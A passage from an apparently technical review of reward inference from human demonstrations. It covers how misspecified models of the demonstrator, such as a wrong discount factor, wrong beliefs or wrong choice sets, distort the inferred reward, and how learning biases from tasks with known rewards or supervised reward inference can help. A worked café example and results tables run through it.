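Rankings carry no information if all the demonstrations are equally good. D-REX avoids this problem by producing worse runs, with the risks described above. Another remedy is to use scores instead of strict rankings. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has a teacher score the learner's own attempts from 0 to 10, which removes the need for demonstrations. It trains on pairs of attempts, and the target probability that the higher-scored attempt is better depends on the difference in score. The target is 0.995 for scores of 9 and 1, and 0.94 for 7 and 6, so a doubtful comparison counts for somewhat less. In the main simulations, a program computed the scores from the true returns.

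In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use still coarser judgements, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Several trajectories can share a rating, and only the order of the ratings matters. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the set of solutions to their problem is complete and as small as possible. On simulated robot tasks, the method matched or outperformed earlier rating-based and preference-based methods, with both human and simulated ratings.

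Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use differences between demonstrators instead of ratings. They assume that everyone's recordings mix actions from one good policy and one bad policy, in unknown proportions. Suppose Ann takes 80 per cent of her actions from the good policy and Ben takes 20 per cent, and both contribute the same number of actions. A classifier trained to predict who took an action should then give Ann a probability of 0.8 for a good action and 0.2 for a bad one. An output of 0.65 means that the action is good with probability 0.75. Because the proportions are unknown, the method alternates between estimating them and scoring the actions. It then trains a policy to take high-scoring actions and uses that policy's runs to refine the scores.

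The recordings would fit equally well if every good action were called bad and Ann's and Ben's proportions were swapped. This ambiguity resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward, and Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking an expert about as few as one action. In simulated control tasks, their method did better than earlier ones even when every demonstrator took only 5 to 15 per cent of their actions from the good policy. But the proportions must differ, because if Ann and Ben were equally skilled, the classifier would output 0.5 for every action, good or bad.

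## What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs, from 2017

Rankings and ratings can replace some assumptions about how people act, but inferring a reward from the demonstrations themselves still requires a model of the demonstrator's behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows. No model of a person is exactly right, and the theorem doesn't establish how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) warned in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the harm could be large and hard to notice.

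An observer can misjudge a person's abilities, knowledge or plans. Someone who takes a useless drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want its side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, an observer may wrongly infer that they enjoy resetting passwords.

In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. A noisily optimal person who cared about the paper would probably have written it on the first day, since waiting brings a small penalty. After six idle days, an observer who models Alice as noisily optimal is very confident that she doesn't care. When she finally does the work, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly their initial beliefs. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never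 becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

Checking predictions may not reveal the error. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that includes the goal but gets some details wrong can easily score lower. The difference becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

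### A more impatient walker

The same thing can happen with the walker who goes to the far café 7 times in 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and r_N = 1, these choices gave r_F = 2.28. If the walker's true discount factor is 0.5, the far café's reward counts for only a quarter of its value at the doorstep, so

0.25 r_F − 1 = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, and r_F ≈ 7.39.

An observer who assumes 0.9 infers 2.28, less than a third of the true figure, yet predicts the walks perfectly. The mistake is harmless on the existing route, because the far café is the better choice under either figure. But if roadworks lengthen the route from two steps to four, the far café is worth only 0.46 to the walker, who should now go to the near one. The observer values the far café at 1.50 and still recommends it.

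That assumes the walker's impatience is part of what they want. If it is instead a bias, and a discount factor of 0.9 would serve them better, the observer makes the opposite mistake on longer routes. At ten steps the far café is worth 2.58, but the observer values it at 0.80 and recommends the near one.

### Biases that reveal more than good behaviour

A demonstrator's bias can make the reward easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with eight departures from perfect planning. Each changed one part of the standard value calculation, such as the choice of the best action, the beliefs about what an action leads to, or the discounting. They measured how well an observer with the correct model of the demonstrator could infer the reward.

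The first tests used 20 random worlds with ten states and 64 possible rewards. With 30-step demonstrations, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfect planner. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result describes each bias only at its most informative strength.

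This is because the best behaviour is often the same under many rewards. A perfect planner goes to the far café every morning whether r_F is 1.3 or 130, while a Boltzmann-rational walker goes more often the more they like it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems the reward can be inferred completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but not at all from perfect behaviour.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer gained 0.004 units of information about the reward, out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed, and the observer gained 0.70 units. They suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, although some demonstrations of this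 task would then involve leaving the road.

These gains depend on having the right model of the demonstrator. Assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless of the actual bias hurt inference far more than any difference between the biases did. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep the prior. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may go to a small reward because they can't see the large one beyond it. A Boltzmann observer concludes the two are worth nearly the same.

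A rough model of the demonstrator's bias often helped. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who mistook a short planning horizon for heavy discounting, or the reverse. These results come from simulated demonstrators in small problems. Chan and colleagues chose simulation because a real person's true reward is unknown, so they could not check the observer's answer against it.

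### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

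The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over all the available options. If the observer includes an option the person never considered, the model counts it as one the person rejected.

Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids containing lava, with randomly drawn sets of routes for the person and for the robot's assumption. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options. In every kind of mismatch they tried, the median regret was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its plan. The averages differed a great deal:

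| Was the best route open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | too large | 0.23 |
| No | partly overlapping | 2.06 |

Negative regret means the error happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets also swaps which robot is right and which is wrong. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero whenever the person would choose the same route from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order.

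The last row includes cases with a regret of nearly 25. In these, the person has two terrible routes to choose from and picks the better one. The robot's set of options leaves out the worse route but includes many good ones, so the chosen route looks like the worst available. The robot then infers that the person wants long walks through lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this case less likely. But a large set can still mislead. In another grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included one that stopped short and avoided the lava. That one extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

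### Which errors are harmless

These experiments cover particular mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out every mistake that the standard behaviour models can tolerate. Let f be the model that the observer assumes and g the one that describes the person. With unlimited data, the observer learns the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns some reward R_h that would produce the same policy under f:

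f(R_h) = g(R*).

The assumed model tolerates the error if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use a weaker standard of equivalence, under which the two rewards must have the same optimal policies, and a stronger one, under which they must rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters when a machine can't find the best policy and has to compare imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce the observed policy and that the reward inferred using f is equivalent to the true one when f is correct.

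Under these conditions, the error is harmless exactly when each person acts as f would predict for some reward equivalent to their own. To find the harmless errors, one therefore needs to know which changes to a reward preserve equivalence. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by scaling, potential shaping and a third change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its average. Their results for the three standard models are as follows:

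| Assumed model | Optimal policies still correct | Ranking of all policies still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | never | never |
| Boltzmann-rational | if every action has some chance and the best is always the likeliest | only if the temperature alone is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | in some cases with no simple description | only if the weight on randomness alone is wrong |

The optimality model fails because it takes even the walker's slips as evidence that the cafés are equally good.

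The Boltzmann model is much more robust. Skalse's 2025 summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum gives the example of someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Contrary to the model, their mistakes don't become rarer as the stakes rise, but the observer still finds the best policy because their most likely action is the best one. That condition fails for the walker who sets out for the far café and nearly always gives in at the door of the near one, since the most likely action there is the wrong one.

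An observer can identify the best policy and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose three cafés are worth 3, 2 and 1 on arrival, and a walker chooses them 60, 15 and 25 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann observer correctly identifies the best café because the walker chooses it most often. But it ranks the worst café above the middle one, so it will recommend the worst if the best one closes.

A wrong temperature preserves the ranking only in the original environment. With r_N = 1, the earlier estimates of r_F (1.76 at temperature 0.5 and 3.33 at temperature 2) both make the far café the better choice. If the route to it grows to six steps, the far café is worth 0.93 under the first estimate and 1.77 under the second, so it remains the better choice only under the second. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee optimal policies after an arbitrary change in the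 transition probabilities or the discount factor, even if the behaviour model is perfect.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The same holds for any behaviour model in which potential shaping or moving reward between an action's outcomes leaves behaviour unchanged. The only exception to the discounting result is for environments where actions do not affect what happens next.

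In the café example, an error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can change which café a machine chooses. Suppose the walker's true discount factor is 0.89 but the observer assumes 0.90. One reward function that fits the walks under this assumption has r_N = 1 and r_F = 2.28, plus a penalty of 180 for entering the first street of the far route and a bonus of 200 for leaving it one step later. At 0.90, the bonus is worth 180 on entering the street, so it cancels the penalty. At 0.89, it is worth 178, which leaves a loss of 2. This loss is larger than the far café's advantage, so a machine that plans with this reward function and the walker's true discount factor will choose the near café.

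Errors about the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose the far café seats the walker in the sun or the shade with equal probability, but the observer thinks the probability of sun is 0.6. A bonus of 8 for sun and a penalty of 12 for shade average to zero under the observer's belief, so adding them doesn't affect the fit. Under the true probabilities they average to −2, or −1.62 after discounting, which again makes the near café look better.

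An observer could rule out such rewards as unrealistic, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. In the simplest case, where only a single transition carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. If only arriving at a café can bring a reward, and r_N is known to be 1, a discount factor of 0.89 gives r_F = 2.33, just 2 per cent above the observer's 2.28. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and real streets can be pleasant or unpleasant.

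### Measuring the size of the error

Under the 2023 theorems, two rewards are either equivalent or not, so a small error counts the same as a large one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between rewards. To remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, they replace each reward with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, then scale that to length 1. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other causes little regret, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

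With this measure, a wrong temperature still causes no error. The results for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities are as bad as before. If all rewards are allowed, even the smallest mistake in either makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, so the inferred reward may be practically unrelated to the true one.

Another theorem covers small changes in the observed policy, which may come from a flaw in the model or from too few demonstrations. If behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can correspond to rewards that rank all policies in nearly opposite ways. For example, someone who goes to the far café 501 times in 1,000 slightly prefers it, and someone who goes 499 times slightly prefers the near one, so their rewards become opposites when scaled to the same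 size.

This theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because a person who is nearly indifferent between policies has hardly anything at stake. Skalse and Abate point out that excluding small rewards doesn't avoid the result, but a person with a large reward can still be nearly indifferent if that reward consists almost entirely of shaping terms. The theorems on discounting and transitions are more serious because they don't depend on indifference. The walker in the example above clearly preferred the far café.

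Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this work with their analysis of ambiguity and extend it to wider classes of policies. They consider it unrealistic to expect a perfectly specified behaviour model, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It then matters whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward.

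### A more hopeful answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reached a more optimistic conclusion, although their first theorem is negative. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the maximum possible. The error has no upper limit if the parameters can take any value.

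The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In the example, the action and the reward parameter θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and high actions normally indicate a high θ. The demonstrator greatly overvalues a tiny interval around one high action, but only when θ is close to 0. If the data consist of just that action, the observer infers a θ near 1 when the true value is near 0. Such data are very unlikely, because the interval is so narrow that the demonstrator almost never chooses from it.

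The positive theorem assumes *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. On average over sets of demonstrations,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)],

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter and θ* the true one. The right-hand average runs over the states the demonstrator visits, and it compares the two policies only at the true reward. Every improvement in the behaviour model, measured this way, therefore tightens the limit on the reward error.

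The proof is short with unlimited data. At the true parameters, the assumed model's average log-likelihood is below the best possible value by exactly the divergence, so the fitted parameters can improve on it by at most that amount. Because the log-likelihood curves by at least c, this limits how far the fitted parameters can be from the true ones. Hong and colleagues also assume log-concavity for the person's behaviour, but with unlimited data the proof needs it only for the assumed model, where it can be checked without observing anyone.

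The check can fail, as it does in Hong and colleagues' grid of nine cells, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The preference for going up weakens and then strengthens as θ grows, so θ = 3 and θ = 7 can make going up equally attractive.

The café problem passes the check if r_F must lie between 0 and 8, but c is only about 0.0027, because walkers who love the far café go there almost every day and small differences in r_F barely change how often they go. If the true discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.90, the bound on the error in r_F is 0.36, and the actual error is 0.05. If the true discount factor is 0.5, the bound is 26, which is useless because r_F can only range from 0 to 8, and the actual error is 5.1.

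Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence in terms of particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the limit is

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. It shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be extremely loose. For 0.90 and 0.89 in the café example, it is about 29, while the actual divergence is 0.00018.

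### From simulated biases to ten people

Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest typical errors are far smaller than these limits. In three grid worlds, an agent could take a long route past lava to a goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Every move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and others discounted future rewards too heavily, while the observer assumed they did neither. Small differences between the true and assumed policies led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

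The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the flight. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and another had not finished training.

For the test with human data, ten people played a simplified version of the game. Many of them misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings and used it as the true demonstrator. They then moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play to this policy. The error in the pad's position fell as the model improved, and no small modelling error caused a large error in the reward.

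This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The observer had to infer only one number, the demonstrator was a clone of ten people's pooled play, and the improved models were made by mixing in the correct one. Researchers modeling a person don't have the correct model, and making theirs more realistic in one respect may make it worse in another.

### Why the results differ

According to Hong and colleagues, a small error in the discount factor causes a limited error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate, however, prove that such an error can make the inferred reward practically worthless. Both results can be true because they depend on different assumptions.

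The most important difference is which rewards each analysis allows. Hong and colleagues assume that a single parameter setting best explains the data, and their experiments vary only one number. That excludes the reward with a penalty of 180 and a bonus of 200. Skalse and Abate allow it, and object that a unique best reward is rare in practice. They also criticise log-concavity as an opaque condition that may not hold in ordinary cases.

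The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters, which can be large when two rewards are equivalent, for instance when one is a hundred times the other, and tiny when they are opposites, as with 0.01 and −0.01. They acknowledge this weakness and recommend better measures for future work. The distance used by Skalse and Abate tracks what a machine would do with the reward, but it ignores the reward's absolute scale.

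Finally, Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible true reward, so a single bad case breaks it. Hong and colleagues instead average over sets of demonstrations and over the states a person visits. The average may be the right measure for a robot that fetches coffee, but for a machine with wide influence over people's lives, a rare, severe error could outweigh many good inferences.

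Which analysis is the better guide to real people depends on facts that these papers don't establish. One is whether the best action is usually the most likely one. If it is, the Boltzmann model is a safe way to find the best policy, but procrastination and giving in to temptation are exceptions. Another is how people discount the future and what they believe their actions will lead to. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, and the theorems allow no margin for error here unless something else restricts the possible rewards. Knowing what rewards people plausibly have would also help, because an observer could then rule out implausible ones without excluding the true one.

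Most of these tests require demonstrations from people whose rewards the researcher already knows. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve this because the same biases may affect their answers, as Chan and colleagues point out. A game with a fixed score provides a known reward, but the experimenter chose it, and people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

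## Learning from tasks whose rewards are known, from 2018

By watching people play a game with a fixed score, an observer can learn how they pursue a goal, though little about what they want from life. Because the observer knows the goal of the game, the observer can see which mistakes the players make and allow for them when the same people pursue a goal the observer doesn't know.

In the café example, a walker who goes far 7 times in 10 may have a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 2.28 for the far café, or a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 7.39. More walks of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Suppose the observer then pays the walker enough that the coffee no longer matters, making the reward 1 at the near café and 6 at the far one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far café is worth 4.86 at the doorstep, and a Boltzmann-rational walker at temperature 1 goes there about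 98 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 1.5, and the walker goes there about 62 per cent of the time. If the walker goes far on 6 of 10 paid walks, that result is about 7,400 times more probable under 0.5 than under 0.9. The observer can then infer that the far café's reward in the original, unpaid walks is 7.39.

This calculation assumes that the observer knows the temperature, because a discount factor of 0.9 with a temperature of 7.7 also predicts 62 per cent. A further paid task, with rewards of 1 and 3, would help separate the two explanations, since the walker would go far 44 per cent of the time under one and 55 per cent under the other. The observer would need a couple of hundred mornings to distinguish these rates with confidence. In general, the more the observer has to learn about the demonstrator, the more varied the known tasks must be.

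### Fitting false beliefs

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses tasks with known rewards to learn what people wrongly believe about the effects of their actions. Economists also inferred beliefs from a known reward in a study of tennis servers described by Rawat and Rust. Reddy and colleagues then use the beliefs to infer new rewards.

They assume that a person acts as the maximum causal entropy model predicts, but plans with an internal set of transition probabilities T̂ that may differ from the real ones. In each training task i, the person's values Q_i should then equal

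E[R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)],

where the average runs over the next states s′ that the person *expects*. Let δ_i(s, a) be the amount by which Q_i misses this target. The method looks for values and beliefs that minimise

−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²,

where π_i is the policy that follows from Q_i, and ρ is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the recorded actions likely. The second ties the values in every task to one shared set of beliefs. The method needs to know the rewards R_i, and it assumes that the beliefs stay fixed.

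With a single training task, the method may attribute to the person the absurd belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Training on several tasks with different goals rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs by assuming that people know which moves are possible but may be wrong about which button produces which move.

They first tested the method on simulated people in a grid of 49 cells, with 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. The method learned how the buttons were mixed up far more easily when the mix-up was the same in every cell than when it varied from cell to cell. In a continuous world, it correctly inferred that a simulated person was steering as if inertia did not exist. In the grid, the learned beliefs also let ordinary IRL recover accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, which it failed to do when it assumed the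 person's beliefs were true. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, without any tasks whose rewards were known, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step approach.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, each making five attempts at each of nine landing pads. They often crashed, and played as if they underestimated gravity. The method searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for those under which the players' actions would make sense, and found that the actions suited a slower game. Reddy and colleagues used this finding to build an assistant that worked out where the player expected each button press to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, the players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less.

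The assistant's results are indirect evidence that the learned beliefs were right, because the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes. The study with people did not test reward inference, which Reddy and colleagues tried only in simulation. Their models of belief were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

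### Learning the whole planner

False beliefs are only one source of planning errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Shah and colleagues, examines whether a neural network can learn a person's entire way of planning, whatever its faults. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. With a noisily rational model, we can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

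Their network, a *value iteration network*, takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the standard planning calculation. In each of ten rounds, it computes a weighted combination of the values of neighbouring cells for each action and keeps the largest result. Training sets the weights, so the network can learn to plan badly in the same way as the demonstrator, for instance by underrating the risk of a slip. Because every operation is differentiable, gradient descent can also adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches an observed one.

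Shah and colleagues tried two algorithms. Algorithm 1 uses known rewards:

1. Train the network to predict the demonstrator's policies from the maps and the known rewards.
2. Freeze the network, and adjust the rewards of the new tasks until it predicts the policies observed there.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Train the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner.
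2. Freeze it, and infer a first estimate of the rewards.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's policies better.

Both algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in all the tasks. Without a further assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem would still apply. Algorithm 1 gets round the theorem by using the known rewards, and Algorithm 2 by using a near-optimal starting point. Without that starting point, Algorithm 2 recovered only 2.6 per cent of the available reward.

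The test worlds were random 14-by-14 grids in which seven cells carried rewards. There were six kinds of demonstrator: optimal, naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sighted, one that overestimated the probability of the most likely outcome, and one that underestimated it. Each had a noiseless and a Boltzmann-noisy version, making twelve in all. Each of the twelve provided 8,000 policies, each covering a whole grid. Algorithm 1 learned from 7,000 of these policies, whose rewards were known, and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000.

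The score is the true reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational planners instead of the actual demonstrator. They also replaced the network with an exact planning calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour. The averages below, grouped by noise level, come from their full table of results.

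| Method | Six noiseless demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (no known rewards) | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues wrote of these results that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases. Chan and colleagues later repeated that the benefit was very limited, and attributed this to the network's brittleness. But the comparison behind this conclusion uses only the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1 and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, the same planner scored 8.7 and Algorithm 1 scored 91.4.

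The exact planner does so badly with noisy demonstrators because it has the wrong behaviour model. With the right noise level, an exact planner might have beaten Algorithm 1 there too, but the table doesn't include that case. Neither kind of error is always the larger one in the table. With noiseless demonstrators, replacing the exact planner with a network lowers the score by about nine points, and learning the biases does no better on average than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that even a biased planner usually ends up at the best location, and that knowing this location is enough to score well. With noisy demonstrators, a wrong assumption about noise lowers the score far more than using a network does.

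Most of the benefit of learning in these tests therefore came from modeling the noise accurately. Learning the systematic biases mattered most for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Algorithm 1 scored about 98.5 on the naive one and 98.8 on the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It did worse on the noisy overconfident demonstrator, scoring 79.2 compared with the Boltzmann network's 84.1.

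### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Algorithm 1 learns how rewards lead to behaviour and then has to invert what it has learned. *Supervised reward inference*, which Schwarzer and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, trains a network to map behaviour directly to a reward, so the network does not have to represent how anyone plans.

The training data consist of many tasks. Each comes with some recorded trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N, and separately with some states s labelled with their true rewards R(s). A network f turns the trajectories into a list of numbers that describes the task, and a network g predicts the reward of any state from that list. Training minimises the average of

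(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s))².

The labelled states need not appear in the trajectories. The trajectories only have to identify the task, while the labelled states should cover every part of the world that a policy might later explore.

In the robot experiments, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) reads each trajectory and summarises it in 100 numbers. A *set transformer*, which ignores the order of its inputs, combines the summaries into 256 numbers for the whole task. Two small networks then encode a state and predict its reward. The first part runs only once per task, which matters because training a policy takes millions of reward predictions. The training loop is as follows:

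1. Pick 16 training tasks at random, and a few trajectories from each.
2. Compute the description of each task from its trajectories.
3. Predict the rewards of that task's labelled states.
4. Adjust all the networks to reduce the squared error, and return to step 1.

For a new task, the method needs only steps 2 and 3, so it infers the reward without a simulator and without action labels.

Suppose that, among the neighbours who went to the far café 7 times in 10, half valued it at 2 and half at 8. For a newcomer who also goes 7 times in 10, a prediction of 5 has the smallest squared error. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the posterior mean applies here too, so 5 is the right reward to plan with, even though nobody has it. Schwarzer and colleagues extend that result to continuous states.

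### What the theorem guarantees

They also prove that supervised reward inference is *asymptotically Bayes-optimal*. As the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward gets arbitrarily close to the posterior mean in every state, and the best policy for it earns as much, on average, as the demonstrations allow. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The state, observation and action spaces are compact, which roughly means bounded and without missing edges, and returns are bounded.
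- The reward function is continuous.
- The possible settings of the network also form a compact set, and a small change in the input changes the prediction by only a small amount, with one limit that applies to all settings.
- Some setting reproduces the posterior mean exactly, and training finds the setting with the lowest squared error on the data.
- The new task and its demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the labelled states can come from anywhere in the state space.

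The proof first shows that with enough tasks, the average error on the training data is close to the true average error for every setting of the network at once. The best setting on the data is therefore close to the best setting overall, which gives the posterior mean. The smoothness assumption then turns closeness at each point into closeness everywhere. If the predicted reward is within δ of the posterior mean in every state, the return of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ). The policy that looks best therefore falls short of the best one by at most

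2δ/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 can reduce the expected discounted return by at most 0.2. The number of labelled states per task can stay fixed because each new task adds more labelled states.

The theorem doesn't assume a model of the demonstrator's behaviour, so a demonstrator may be lazy, perverse or merely pointing, provided that the training demonstrators behaved in the same way. But it doesn't establish how many tasks are enough, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee the lowest possible error. The harder of Schwarzer and colleagues' robot tasks also has a reward that jumps when the object reaches its goal, which conflicts with the continuity assumption.

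### Learning from a pointing robot

The experiments used two simulated robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. In one, the arm had to reach a point in space. In the other, it had to pick up an object and place it at a point. The researchers programmed five kinds of demonstrator:

| Demonstrator | What the arm does | Demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | moves towards the goal, but heads for a random place at a fixed fraction of steps | 100 |
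| Psychic | moves precisely to a point displaced from the goal, in some cases its mirror image | 1 |
| Hard | draws a circle around the goal's mirror image | 10 |
| Gesture | moves towards the place where the object should go, without touching the object | 100 |
| Noisy gesture | does the same, with random moves mixed in | 100 |

The score is the average progress towards the goal, where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the goal. Even a perfect policy scores below 1, because the average includes the time spent getting there. From gestures alone, Schwarzer and colleagues inferred rewards that led to a score of 0.822 on picking and placing, against 0.903 for policies trained on the true reward. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL scored zero or less, as expected, because they learned from the same gestures without any data from other tasks, and an arm that copies a gesture doesn't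 pick anything up. The result depended on 100 gestures per task, so it isn't few-shot inference.

In the reaching task, a consistent error did little harm. The method did well with a single psychic demonstration, because a network can learn to undo a fixed displacement. Noise is harder to handle because it destroys information, but the method still did well with one demonstration in which the arm moved towards a random place in 87 per cent of steps.

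The researchers then varied the amount of training data, using the hard demonstrator. The scores were:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
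| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

For reaching, adding tasks helped more than adding labels per task. Training on 320 tasks with 100 labels each (32,000 labels in total) gave a score of 0.78, while training on 80 tasks took 80,000 labels to reach about the same score. Picking and placing needs many tasks and many labels per task. Its scores are also less certain, with standard errors of up to 0.09, so the apparent drop from 0.77 to 0.71 may be due to chance.

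Schwarzer and colleagues also reran Shah and colleagues' grid experiment. They gave a version of their network the demonstrator's full policy and trained it to return the reward of every cell. It came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on each. Both methods had 7,000 policies with known rewards, although Schwarzer and colleagues set 2,000 of theirs aside to check progress. Learning from data therefore doesn't have to cause the loss that had made Shah and colleagues pessimistic. Schwarzer and colleagues think their method does better because it doesn't have to approximate a planner and then invert the approximation. It may also have learned what a typical grid looks like, since the same random process produced the training and test rewards, whereas Algorithm 1 fits each new reward with no such prior.

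### Rewards that a policy can exploit

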